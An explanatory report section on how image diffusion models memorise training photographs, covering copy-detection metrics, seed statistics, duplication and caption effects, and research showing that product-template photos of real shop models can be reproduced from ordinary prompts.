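Two unrelated pictures can score as close matches because both have plain backgrounds, and comparing them tile by tile doesn't help if the background fills nearly the whole picture. When Carlini and colleagues compared about a million outputs from their CIFAR-10 models with the whole training set, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies and green landscapes, even with a threshold of 0.05.

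They solved this by asking whether an output $\hat x$ was unusually close to one training picture $x$ compared with other similar ones:

$$\ell(\hat x, x; S_{\hat x}) = \frac{\ell_2(\hat x, x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S_{\hat x}}\ell_2(\hat x, y)}$$

The set $S_{\hat x}$ contains the $n = 50$ training pictures nearest to the output, and $\alpha = 0.5$. A value below 1 means that the output is less than half as far from $x$ as it is from those 50 on average. One generated blue sky was only 0.06 from a training picture, but it was about as close to many others. If its average distance to the 50 is also 0.06, the value is 2. Another output was 0.07 from its nearest training picture and more than 0.2 from almost all the rest. If its average distance to the 50 is 0.2, the value is 0.7. The researchers counted this output as a copy even though its plain distance was larger than the sky's.

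Passport photographs could cause the same problem. The background is plain and the head is always in the same place, so a generated face may lie within a distance of 0.15 from a real person's photograph without being a copy. The researchers didn't test this, but anyone auditing portraits should compare the output with other people's portraits as well.

Copy detectors can give false alarms too. Somepalli and colleagues examined a model trained on ImageNet, a large research set of labelled photographs. Similarity scores reached about 0.65, but the highest-scoring outputs they inspected included no exact copies, only pictures very similar to training pictures. A score that indicates copying in one collection can therefore reflect only a lack of variety in another.

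### Missed copies

A photograph's owner may care most about a partial copy, for example an output that reproduces a face exactly and puts it in a new setting. Whole-image distance tends to miss these, and Somepalli and colleagues explain why. Imagine an output that combines a car from one training picture with a tree from another. Any true distance obeys the triangle inequality:

$$d(\text{car},\text{tree}) \le d(\text{output},\text{car}) + d(\text{output},\text{tree})$$

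The two training pictures have nothing in common, so the left side is large. At least one of the distances on the right must also be large, so the measure will miss at least one of the two copies. Somepalli and colleagues also tried splitting each picture's list of numbers into chunks and keeping only the best-matching chunk. This worked better than most of the other measures they compared for pictures that share only a part, but they used SSCD for Stable Diffusion because it was much faster.

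Small shifts also cause misses. Stable Diffusion trained on random square crops of non-square pictures, so a tester would need to try every alignment of the output against the original. Webster shows obvious copies that the test missed because of a slightly different crop or a small distortion. Another, from Midjourney, narrowly missed the threshold, although the model produced nearly the same picture every time.

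Someone checking one photograph can avoid many of these errors by looking at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues found their extra 13 copies this way.

### How many seeds

A model may reproduce a photograph under some seeds and not others. If a prompt produces a copy with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one copy in $n$ outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a prompt produces a copy of the training photograph 2% of the time, four outputs have an 8% chance of including one, ten have an 18% chance, and 500 are almost certain to include one. A test that finds no copy only puts an upper limit on the prompt's rate of copying. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 0.6% after 500 outputs and 53% after four.

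But generating 500 outputs helps less if the test also requires a group of ten copies. If each output has a 2% chance of reproducing the photograph, the expected number of copies is ten, and the Carlini audit would flag the caption only a little over half the time. At 1%, it would flag the caption about 3% of the time, even though the photograph would typically appear five times among the outputs. The researchers needed groups because their method had to work without the originals. A private individual who has the photograph can compare every output with it directly, so a single copy is enough.

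Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, checked the 500 captions that Webster had released as candidates and that many later papers treat as memorised. Some captions produce copies only with particular seeds, some produce badly degraded pictures, and others produce pictures that match the wrong training picture. Kim and No kept only the 86 captions labelled as exact copies and added 372 from a newer collection. A caption from that collection qualified only if the pictures generated from all ten seeds scored at least 0.5 on SSCD against a single training picture. This filter suits researchers who need reliable test cases, but it would be a poor test of whether somebody's photograph is safe, because it discards a photograph that is reproduced with nine of the ten seeds.

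Running a prompt with many seeds still tests only the prompts that somebody tried. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes the general point that failing to extract a picture doesn't necessarily mean the model hasn't memorised it, although successful extraction is evidence of memorisation.

### Searching without the caption

Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models*, start from the photograph and work backwards. Their software searches for a range of seeds that all make the model output that photograph. It describes the range by a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each number in the seed, and then measures how far this is from ordinary random noise:

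$$\text{InvMM} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln\sigma_i^2 - 1\right)$$

If every mean is 0 and every variance is 1, the score is 0, which means that ordinary seeds reproduce the photograph. A higher score means that the software had to choose the seeds more selectively, so the memorisation is weaker. The software also searches for a prompt, so the tester doesn't need the caption.

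Ma and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 76 pictures that Webster had found to be memorised and 50 random ones. Without captions, the score identified 84% of the memorised pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%. With captions, it identified all of them. They suggest that the figure is lower without captions because other prompts can get the model to reproduce some pictures better than their own captions do. The score may also be less accurate without captions.

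The method requires the model's weights, and because the tester supplies the photograph, a success is not extraction in Carlini and colleagues' sense. The search found suitable seeds for every picture it tried from two sets of face photographs, although the models trained on those sets showed no obvious copying in normal use. A tester therefore has to compare the photograph's score with those of other pictures. Even so, some pictures outside the training set scored as more memorised than some in it.

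Sharma and Martiniani add a large amount of noise to a picture, let the model remove it, and repeat this up to thousands of times, without using a caption or a target photograph. Eventually the process often settles on an image that keeps recurring. In one run of 10,000 cycles on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it stayed on a room with a yellow chair for more than 2,000 cycles and later moved to a white couch below some paintings. Both are shop templates that Somepalli and colleagues had already traced to duplicated training images. Other runs ended on stock photographs and watermarks. Ordinary sampling rarely produces some of these pictures, so an audit based on captions will probably miss them. However, the method can't target a chosen person's photograph.

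### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the version of Imagen in the 2023 audit are several generations old. Webster's 2023 counts already suggested that exact copying had become less common in some later systems:

| Model | Exact | Template | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney 4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
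| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 32 | 15 |

OpenJourney and RealisticVision are fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1, and they still copy the same photographs as the original model. A private individual's photograph can therefore stay exposed in fine-tuned versions of a model after the developer has replaced the original.

The low numbers for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney may understate how many photographs these models memorised. Webster tested them with captions that had scored highly on Stable Diffusion 1, and typed only about 100 into Midjourney by hand. This method would have missed photographs that only the newer model had memorised. The paper is also inconsistent about Stable Diffusion 2, since its text says that Webster found no exact copies.

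Later measurements also show that Stable Diffusion 2 copies less. Ma and colleagues found weaker memorisation in version 2.1 than in version 1.4 for the same pictures, and Kim and No report that exact copying fell substantially. The developers had removed duplicates from the training data, but Kim and No attribute the fall to a change in how the model handles short prompts. Both changes were made at once, so these comparisons can't separate their effects.

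Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly still uses the old model and Webster's list. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses the 446 captions whose training pictures were still available, with 20 seeds each, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and also tests version 2.1 and RealisticVision. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) removes duplicates and mismatched pairs, leaving 70 exact and 24 template cases. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses all 500 captions, with four outputs for each. Most of these papers aim to explain or prevent memorisation, which requires only a list of known cases, so they don't look for new ones. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) states that exact copying is much rarer in newer models, and cites Webster's 2023 paper for this.

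For SDXL, a larger successor to these models, *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) reports that collections of verified memorised pictures "remain limited". The researchers therefore fine-tuned SDXL on 51 of Webster's pictures to have something to test. Tests on the fine-tuned model don't show that SDXL as released copies anything. Kim and No say that the more recent Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX "have not yet been systematically examined for memorization".

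Some newer image generators are autoregressive models rather than diffusion models. They predict each piece of a picture from the pieces before it. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) reports extracting 698 training pictures from one of them, VAR-d30. The paper's membership test identified 95% of training pictures at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 6% for similar tests on diffusion models. So if a company moves its service from a diffusion model to an autoregressive one, an earlier test that failed to find someone's photograph is no longer good evidence that the service can't reproduce it.

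## Which photographs are most likely to be memorised

People who can't test every photograph of themselves can start with those that have many copies online, which is the clearest warning sign of memorisation. Unusual pictures are also at more risk, at least in some models, and so are pictures whose captions no other picture shares. The risk also depends on the size of the model, how long the developers trained it and how much data they used, which the person in the photograph can't control and usually can't find out.

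### Duplicates

In the 2023 audit of Stable Diffusion, Nasr and colleagues counted how many copies of each extracted picture the training data contained. Most had at least 100. The researchers had searched only among heavily duplicated pictures, so a photograph with 20 copies might also be memorised. A memorised photograph can be a tiny part of the data, since 100 copies among 160 million pictures is less than one in a million.

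Experiments in which researchers add the copies themselves give stronger evidence that duplication causes memorisation. *From Modes to Memories* trained a model on CIFAR-10 after repeating 64 of its thumbnails between 2 and 800 times each. Those thumbnails and their repeats made up at most about a quarter of the training set, but a third of the pictures the model generated were copies of them.

The researchers also measured how strongly the model had memorised each picture. They gave the network a clean picture, set the noise level as though the picture were noisy, and fed each output back in up to 50 times. An ordinary picture soon changes into something else, while a memorised one stays the same. The score is the highest noise level at which the picture remains unchanged. Pictures that appeared once in the training data had a median score of 0.142, hardly above the 0.137 for pictures that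 were not in it. For pictures with eight or more copies, the medians were between 1.04 and 1.43. Most of the increase came from the first few copies, since going from 8 copies to 800 raised the score by a factor of only 1.38.

A model can memorise duplicated pictures without memorising the rest of its training set. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that when some pictures in CIFAR-10 were duplicated, a model trained on the dataset memorised those pictures but still generated new ones from the rest.

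But duplication doesn't explain all memorisation. When Nasr and colleagues removed the duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the new model still reproduced 986 training pictures, compared with 1,280 before. They also compared the 1,280 with the 361 pictures memorised by a generative adversarial network, a different kind of image generator. The two lists shared 244 pictures, when about ten would be expected if each model had memorised pictures at random. Duplicates probably account for part of the overlap, but the researchers conclude that some pictures are inherently easier to memorise than others.

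### How a private person's photograph gets copied

Nasr and colleagues sorted the extracted pictures by subject and licence, but not by how they spread across the web, so it is unclear which kinds of copying put the largest number of private individuals at risk.

Profile pictures are likely candidates for memorisation. An estate agent's portrait may appear on the employer's website, in several directories, on review pages and in a conference programme, often with the agent's name as the alternative text. The Lotz portrait was also a profile picture, taken from Wikipedia.

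Shop and stock photographs usually circulate without the name of the person pictured. A clothing brand may send the same pictures to every retailer that sells a garment, and a stock agency can license one photograph of a model posing as a patient to many dental practices. Products for sale made up 17% of the images Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, which suggests that shop listings are a common source of duplicates.

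News syndication is probably the fastest way for a private individual's photograph to become heavily duplicated. An agency may distribute a picture of an accident victim copied from the victim's own social media page, so a family photograph can spread this way without the family doing anything.

A photograph may appear on more web pages than it has copies in the training data. Nasr and colleagues note that dataset builders commonly drop entries with the same image address and caption. If 300 pages load the same file with the same caption, the dataset may list it only once, but if each page stores its own copy, the addresses differ and all 300 copies may stay in.

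### Photographs that appear only once

Most photographs of private individuals probably appear online once or a handful of times. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a model can reproduce a picture that has no duplicates. They tried to extract the most unusual pictures, where they expected the most success. Using CLIP, they counted a picture as more unusual the further it was, on average, from the 1,000 most similar ones. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of the 10,000 most unusual pictures in its own training data.

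Three out of 500 is 0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 1.7%. For Stable Diffusion, zero out of 10,000 implies a rate below about 0.03%. Both rates measure how often the extraction procedure succeeded, and it may have missed some memorised pictures.

The Imagen result shows that a model can memorise a picture from a single copy, so people whose photograph appears only once in the training data can't assume it is safe. They also have no duplicates to alert them to the risk. But the result doesn't show that ordinary photographs are in much danger, because the 500 pictures were extremely unusual, meaning unlike other pictures according to CLIP. A wedding photograph is special to the family but not unusual in this sense, because the web has many similar ones. Nasr and colleagues do not report whether any of the three pictures that Imagen reproduced showed a person.

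Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, offer an explanation for why isolation matters. Where many training pictures lie close together, the network blends them and produces something new. A picture with no close neighbours has nothing to blend with. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen training picture falls within a certain distance of picture $x$, and let $P$ be the number of training pictures. In their theory, the model copies $x$ when, roughly,

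$$P \cdot p(x) < 1$$

The left side is the expected number of neighbours of $x$. The theory predicts a sharp boundary, but in experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA the change was gradual. As the training set grew, the models stopped copying pictures with many neighbours first and isolated pictures last. Portraits of people wearing hats vary more than those of people without hats, and the models memorised more of the hat portraits.

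Another 2026 paper, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings of symbols built from common and rare parts. The models memorised strings made of common parts first, even when every string was unique. The researchers also report the effect in models trained on images.

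The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of rarity. Merger and Goldt measured how far a whole picture is from its neighbours, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at how common a picture's parts are and how early in training the model copies the picture. A studio portrait could be made of very common parts and still have no close neighbour. Neither paper shows what happens in a model trained on billions of web images, so duplication is a much more reliable warning sign of memorisation than rarity is.

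A model can also retain an unusual picture that it practically never outputs. In a second experiment for *From Modes to Memories*, the researchers added pictures from other collections to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 1 to 32 copies of each. However unusual the added pictures were, they appeared among 100,000 outputs only if the model had trained on about eight or more copies. But the test that feeds a picture back through the network detected the most unusual ones, coloured handwritten digits, even when the model had trained on a single copy. Among the added pictures that the model never generated, the test flagged 88% of the digits but only 22% of a set of more ordinary photographs, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

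These models took no text prompts, whereas a prompt can steer a text-to-image generator towards a picture it would almost never generate at random.

### Distinctive captions

A caption can have much the same effect as a large number of copies. *From Modes to Memories* shows this for a hypothetical network that has minimised the training loss perfectly. Given a noisy picture $x$, a noise level $\sigma$ and a caption $c$, that network would output a weighted average of its training pictures $x_i$:

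$$D(x,c)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_i(c)\,e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j \pi_j(c)\,e^{-\lVert x-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $\pi_i(c)$ is the share of training pictures with caption $c$ that are copies of picture $i$, so duplicates raise it. The exponential gives less weight to pictures further from $x$, so when $x$ is near an isolated picture, the other pictures get less weight.

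With no caption, a picture that appears once among 160 million has a share of one in 160 million, and this ideal network would output it about that often. If no other picture has the same caption, the picture's share under that caption is 1, and the network would output it every time it was given that caption. Merger and Goldt similarly describe a prompt as narrowing the set of training pictures that the model draws on.

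Real networks are far from this ideal, but captions affect them too. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* found that random labels alone were enough to make a CIFAR-10 model start copying its training images. *From Modes to Memories* paired photographs memorised by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the wrong captions. The paper's score ranked a correct pair above a mismatched one about 90% of the time, so the model's memorisation of a photograph depended partly on its caption.

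A photograph captioned with a private individual's full name is probably more likely to be memorised than the same photograph captioned "woman smiling", because a full name is often distinctive. But a distinctive caption is rarely enough by itself. A web-sized dataset must contain millions of captions that occur only once, and Stable Diffusion did not reproduce any of the 10,000 unusual pictures. The model also has to learn the link between caption and picture, which is easier with many copies of the picture or a larger network.

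### Model size, training time and dataset size

Diffusion models stop copying their training pictures and generate new ones once they are trained on enough of them. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, using portraits from CelebA with duplicates filtered out. They trained pairs of networks on separate sets of the same size, then started both from the same random noise. With up to 100 portraits each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training pictures. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced almost the same face, which no longer resembled anyone in either training set, because both had learned what faces look like in general. Some collections of patient scans are small enough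 that a model trained on them might copy them.

Training time matters as well. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey CelebA portraits and checked the outputs as training went on. In their main set of runs, the pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began later, at a time that grew in proportion to the number of portraits $n$:

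$$\tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n$$

By this formula, a model trained on 1,000 portraits starts to copy after about 300,000 steps, and one trained on 10,000 after about 3 million. Developers can avoid copies by stopping training once the pictures are good but before copying starts. Doubling the width of the network roughly halved the time before copying began. Beyond a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, the researchers expect no copying however long training continues, because the network can't store that much detail.

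Copying began later with larger datasets even when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every training step. After the same number of steps, every model had trained on each of its portraits equally often, so the delay can't be due only to networks training on each portrait less often when the dataset is larger.

The figure of 300 applies only to these experiments, whose largest network had 16 million parameters, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion. But *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) also finds that the amount of training before memorisation starts is proportional to dataset size. It argues that this largely explains why practical models don't memorise, since they would need more training than is feasible.

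That is a reasonable explanation of why Stable Diffusion doesn't copy most of its training data, but it is incomplete, because Stable Diffusion did memorise some photographs. The formula gives one starting time for memorisation across a whole dataset in which every picture has the same number of copies. A model can probably stop training long before it would copy a typical picture, but after more than enough training to memorise one with hundreds of copies.

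According to Nasr and colleagues, Imagen is larger than Stable Diffusion, with 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained it for more steps on a smaller dataset. With only two models to compare, nobody can tell which of these differences contributes most to memorisation. It is also hard to predict whether newer generators will be safer, because developers may increase both model size, which makes memorisation more likely, and the amount of data, which makes it less likely.

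### Outputs that depend on no single photograph

In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT started with a generated picture and asked whether it depended on any particular training picture. The direct test is to remove one training picture, retrain the model, and generate again from the same starting noise, but doing this for every picture would take far too much computation. They instead built each generator as an ensemble of networks trained on different parts of the data and averaged the networks' outputs. To remove a picture's influence, they switched off the networks trained on it.

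For each output $y$, they generate the alternatives $y_{-i}$ that result from removing each item $i$, and take the largest change:

$$r(y)=\max_i\,\lVert y-y_{-i}\rVert$$

They call this the counterfactual radius. If it is small, no single item in the training data made much difference to the output.

*Nature Communications* published the full study in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), the researchers trained 24 ensembles on datasets of between 256 and more than 160,000 images, and the radius shrank steadily as the datasets grew. They also trained 1,282 separate models without ensembles and found the same pattern at small scale. For portraits from CelebA, they removed all the pictures of one person at once. With enough data, according to MIT, this often leaves the output unchanged.

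This is compatible with the Lotz portrait, because the study describes typical outputs and near-copies are very rare. Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for people who license pictures, reports that Dai and Gifford themselves say commercial-scale models still produce near-copies at a rate of roughly one in a million. The 2024 study summarises each model by the geometric mean of its radii. If one output in a million had a radius 100 times that of the others, it would multiply the geometric mean by $100^{1/1{,}000{,}000}$, an increase of less than 0.001%.

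Removing one file at a time can also miss a duplicated photograph. If a portrait has 300 copies and the test removes one, the model can still reproduce the portrait because of the other 299, so no single file appears responsible for the near-copy. Removing all of a person's pictures together avoids this. The ensembles may also memorise less than ordinary models, because averaging the networks can weaken the influence of a picture that only some of them trained on.

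Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford tentatively explain this by suggesting that the features that shape an output may occur in so many training pictures that removing any one changes little. This fits Merger and Goldt's account, in which the exceptions are pictures with no close neighbours. The study also found that in models trained on tens of thousands of images, the training picture most similar to an output was almost never its cause. Some resemblance between a generated face and a real person's therefore does not show that the face came from that person's photograph. A near-copy that also reproduces the background, clothes and lighting is much stronger evidence.

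### A family photograph and a copied portrait

Suppose a mother posts one photograph of her children on a beach to a blog, with the caption "Summer holiday". The photograph has no duplicates, the training data probably contains many similar scenes, and other pictures share the caption. Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced none of 10,000 far more unusual pictures, so it is very unlikely to memorise this one. The risk may be higher in a model like Imagen, but the 0.6% rate came from its most unusual pictures and is probably much too high for a beach photograph. She would have more reason to worry if the caption gave the children's full names, something in the picture were very rare, or other websites had copied the photograph.

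Suppose a physiotherapist's portrait appears on 300 pages, most of which use her name as the caption. If each page stores its own file and all of them end up in a dataset the size of Stable Diffusion's, the dataset will hold 300 copies of her portrait. Most of the extracted pictures had at least 100. But most heavily duplicated pictures were not extracted. In the audits, 0.03% of the captions tried on Stable Diffusion and 2.3% of those tried on Imagen produced copies, and neither group matches her case exactly. Her risk is far higher than the family's, and she has good reason to test the portrait using her name and the captions from those pages, but any given model probably hasn't memorised it.

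She should also check where the pages load the picture from. If 290 of them use one file on her employer's website with the same caption, the dataset may contain only 11 entries for her portrait. Eleven is more than the eight copies at which the small CIFAR-10 models began to reproduce pictures, but those models had trained on only about 10,000 images. Nobody has established the equivalent number for a commercial generator.

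## Real people who appear when no name is asked for

A physiotherapist whose portrait is all over the web can test a diffusion model with her own name, but someone who once modelled T-shirts usually can't, because shops publish the picture without naming the person in it. The product's name is the prompt most likely to reproduce the picture. Yarkoni and Livni (2025) looked for such pictures in *Low Resource Reconstruction Attacks Through Benign Prompts*, which they revised with Mahmood Sharif in June 2026 and renamed *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*. The paper provides the most direct evidence so far that image generators reproduce people who are not celebrities. Carlini and colleagues may well have extracted pictures of such people too, but they printed only those of public figures.

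### One person, thousands of shirts

A print-on-demand shop prints a design on a T-shirt only after somebody orders it, so it has no finished shirt to photograph. Its software starts with one photo of a person in a shirt and lays each design over the fabric, using a mask that marks where the design goes. A shop with 10,000 designs can publish 10,000 pictures of the same person in the same pose, and other websites may reuse them. The captions give the name of the design followed by the same product name, such as "Classic T-Shirt".

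The idealised network from the previous section, which outputs a weighted average of its training pictures, shows why this is a problem. Suppose that all the pictures with "Classic T-Shirt" in their captions share one template. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 wherever the pictures are identical and 0 where the design goes. Each training picture is then $x_i = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot d_i$, where $f$ is the fixed part, $d_i$ is the design and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, so the average is

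$$\sum_i w_i x_i = m\odot f + (1-m)\odot\sum_i w_i d_i$$

The weights affect only the design, so the fixed part comes out exactly. A network that has linked the phrase to this group of pictures can therefore reproduce the person's face whether the prompt asks for a blue shirt or a floral one. Real networks only approximate this. Shops also use several templates for each product, so which person appears may depend on the seed.

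Yarkoni and Livni tested the link between phrase and picture by creating one themselves. They photographed a coffee mug in three places in their lab, laid 18 patterns over it, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the 54 resulting pictures, each captioned with its pattern and the words "Coffee Mug". When they prompted the model for mugs, including mugs with patterns it had not trained on, it reproduced the photographs around the changing pattern. In a second version, they used professional mock-ups with the patterns blended in more realistically, and the model copied objects and mixed scenes but did not reproduce a whole template. The experiment supports their explanation, although a model fine-tuned on 54 pictures memorises far more easily than one trained on a web-sized collection.

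Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because two pictures of the same person in different shirts are not duplicates in the usual sense. Webster found that memorised templates often had few duplicates but a very large number of near-duplicates that differed in one region. *MemBench* (2024) found that Stable Diffusion copied pictures of shirts then on sale, and suggests that repeated layouts also explain why Stable Diffusion 2 still memorises pictures after its developers removed duplicates. A shop model can therefore judge the risk better by counting the pictures that show them in any shirt than by counting the copies of one picture.

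### From shop categories to templates

Earlier searches mostly started from captions in the training data. Yarkoni and Livni assumed only that the data included shop pages. They asked ChatGPT for print-on-demand sites that appear in LAION-5B and looked up archived versions of those sites from March 2021, shortly before the last web crawl used for the dataset. They took 108 phrases, such as "Unisex T-Shirt" and "Beach Towel", from the sites' product categories.

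They added a short description, such as "Galaxy", "Floral", "blue" or "I Heart ML", to each phrase and generated 25 to 50 pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The total was 11,400 pictures, about 15,000 times fewer than in the 2023 audit, and one graphics card was enough to generate them.

They then searched for outputs that matched everywhere except in the design. Because each prompt named the product, such as a T-shirt, they could use an image-segmentation model to find it and then mask it out. They turned the rest of each picture into a CLIP embedding and linked any two pictures whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95. They treated even a group of two as suspicious, where Carlini and colleagues had required ten, but they then checked the groups by eye. They also looked through the outputs for templates that the software had missed.

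Of the 108 phrases, 43 produced at least one template, and Yarkoni and colleagues identified 67 templates in all. Some phrases produced several templates. Templates could also recur across phrases, as with one background that appeared for "iPhone Wallet", "Galaxy Case" and several other phone accessories.

The 40% is the share of product phrases that produced a template at all, however rarely, not the share of product prompts that return a real person. Most of the products were household goods or accessories, whose pictures may show no person, only a rug in a furnished room, for example. The researchers found templates in 15 product categories, three of which were clothing (T-shirts, dresses and shoes). The number of people exposed is therefore probably well below 67.

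### Tracing the people in the pictures

A picture of a person that a model generates repeatedly could still show an invented face, so somebody has to find the original photograph to show that the person is real. The researchers used Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures, and looked through shop sites under the product category in the prompt. They matched generated pictures of several people to shop pictures, including one generated from the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt".

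Finding the shop picture usually doesn't reveal who the person is. The researchers identified only one of the people by name, using a 2018 GQ article headlined "The accidental model of the alt-right". That coverage made the person unusually easy to name, but it also means they are not the clearest example of a private individual. The others are better examples, but less about them can be checked without a name.

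The automatic search also missed the generated picture of the named person. The researchers found it by comparing outputs with the pictures on the shop sites. Evidently, a model can reproduce someone's picture without producing it often enough for a search for repeats to find it.

Yarkoni and colleagues also ran a study with 70 human judges. Judgements of this kind can support the claim that an output is a copy, but not that a stranger who saw only the output would know who the person was. The researchers couldn't find names for most of the models pictured, even with the source pictures.

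### Prompts that people had really typed

The researchers wrote the prompt "Floral Unisex T-Shirt" themselves. To find out whether ordinary users would also get templates, they tested prompts from two public collections of what users had typed. Eight of 20 Midjourney prompts reproduced a template, as did 7 of 15 from DiffusionDB, which holds prompts by users of Stable Diffusion. One of the DiffusionDB prompts was "Walter White Wall Mural". The user wanted a picture of the television character, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a scene matching a shop's picture of a wall mural with oranges on it.

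This shows that people can reproduce a shop template without trying to, but not how often they do. The researchers selected the 35 prompts, so the results can't be applied to everything that users type, most of which has nothing to do with printed products. The samples are also small. Even if the prompts had been drawn at random from all prompts of this kind, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 19% to 64% for the Midjourney prompts and from 21% to 73% for those from DiffusionDB. A template also doesn't have to include a person, as the mural shows.

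The result still weakens one reassurance about the 2023 audit, that hardly anyone would type the exact caption of a stranger's photograph. Shop pictures can be reproduced without their exact captions. The prompt "Galaxy Print Universal Fit Car Seat Covers" reproduced a picture whose caption in LAION was about car seat covers for horse lovers. Blocking names in prompts would not stop such a prompt either, because it doesn't contain one.

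### Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and Midjourney 6.1

The researchers took the phrases that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried them on three later models: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux Schnell and Midjourney 6.1. All three still reproduced some templates, though less than the older models did. The phrase "Abstract Art Essential T-Shirt", which had given nearly exact copies on Midjourney 4, gave pictures on version 6.1 that closely resembled the source but differed in places.

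Stable Diffusion 3.5 had become harder to attack, and Yarkoni and Livni suggest that this was because its developers had loosened the link between captions and pictures during training. A short prompt that made version 1.4 reproduce a picture of a round beach towel no longer worked. But when the researchers found the picture's source on Amazon and used the long product title as the prompt, the model produced distorted versions of the same picture. The newer model may therefore still retain something of a photograph even when a short prompt fails to reproduce it.

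These are selected examples that do not measure how often copying occurs, and they could mislead in either direction. The researchers chose phrases already known to work on an old model, so they could easily have missed templates that only the newer ones had memorised. This is plausible because when they tried DeepFloyd, a model of about the same age as Stable Diffusion 1.4, they found templates that the older search had not. On the other hand, a handful of resemblances picked out by eye is weak evidence that copying is common. The three models date from 2024, and the study does not cover generators released since.

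### One person's tattoo, another person's hair

Some outputs combine parts of several shop pictures, which the researchers call interpolation. For "Essential T-Shirt" prompts, they found generated people with a tattoo copied from one real model and hair from another. In the example they discuss, the tattoo clearly comes from a real photograph, but the picture as a whole does not closely resemble that photograph.

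Whole-image distance tends to miss such blends, as in Somepalli and colleagues' example of the car and the tree, and it can miss even a simple template. Suppose an output copies a shop picture exactly, including the face, but changes the design on the shirt. If the shirt fills 40% of the picture and differs there by 0.4, the distance over the whole image is $\sqrt{0.4\times 0.4^2}\approx 0.25$, well above the 0.15 threshold for a near-copy. The tile distance from the 2023 audit is even worse for this purpose because it uses the tile that matches least, which will be on the shirt.

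Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, compare the foreground and background separately. If the whole generated picture matches a training picture, their software records an exact copy. Otherwise, it checks the foregrounds and then the backgrounds. They point out that a copied background colour does much less harm than a copied identifying feature, which a single score for the whole picture can't show. When they generated 20 pictures for each of Webster's 500 prompts, the outputs of a single prompt matched as many as 17 different training images. The method could still miss a copied face in a T-shirt picture, because the shirt and the face are both in the foreground, and a new shirt design lowers the foreground score even if the face is identical. Masking only the shirt, as Yarkoni and colleagues do, avoids this, but it works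 only when the tester knows which part is supposed to change.

Yarkoni and Livni argue that tattoos, haircuts and poses can identify someone in a blended picture even where the face is deformed, as Stable Diffusion's faces often are, or outside the frame. This seems right for a large and unusual tattoo, which a friend might recognise at once and a stranger could look for in other photographs. Hair and pose are much weaker evidence, since thousands of people share them. A blend might also point to the wrong person, for example if someone recognises the tattoo and assumes that the face belongs to the same man. The claim is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether anyone can recognise a person from a blended output.

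Templates can also appear when the prompt names a different product. The prompt "Abstract Art Tank Top" produced a tank top against a background the researchers recognised from T-shirt pictures. The shop might have used that background for both products, so the researchers prompted the model they had fine-tuned on mugs for a tea cup. The backgrounds came from the mug pictures or closely resembled them, even though no training picture was labelled as a tea cup. Someone checking for their own T-shirt photograph should therefore also try prompts for related garments.

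### Paid models in public pictures

An obvious objection is that nothing private has leaked, because the people posed for product pictures, presumably for money, and shops have shown those pictures publicly. The researchers printed images only of people whose original picture was already easy to find online.

The people modelling the clothes agreed to advertise a product, not to appear by default when someone asks a generator for a picture of a T-shirt, even if the image reveals nothing secret about them. The main harm is that they appear in pictures they know nothing about, wearing whatever the prompt asks for. Print-on-demand shops caused a similar problem before image generators did, since their software adds strangers' slogans to the shirts in models' photos. A shop can withdraw a listing or replace its template photo, but neither step changes a generator that has already trained on the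 old one.

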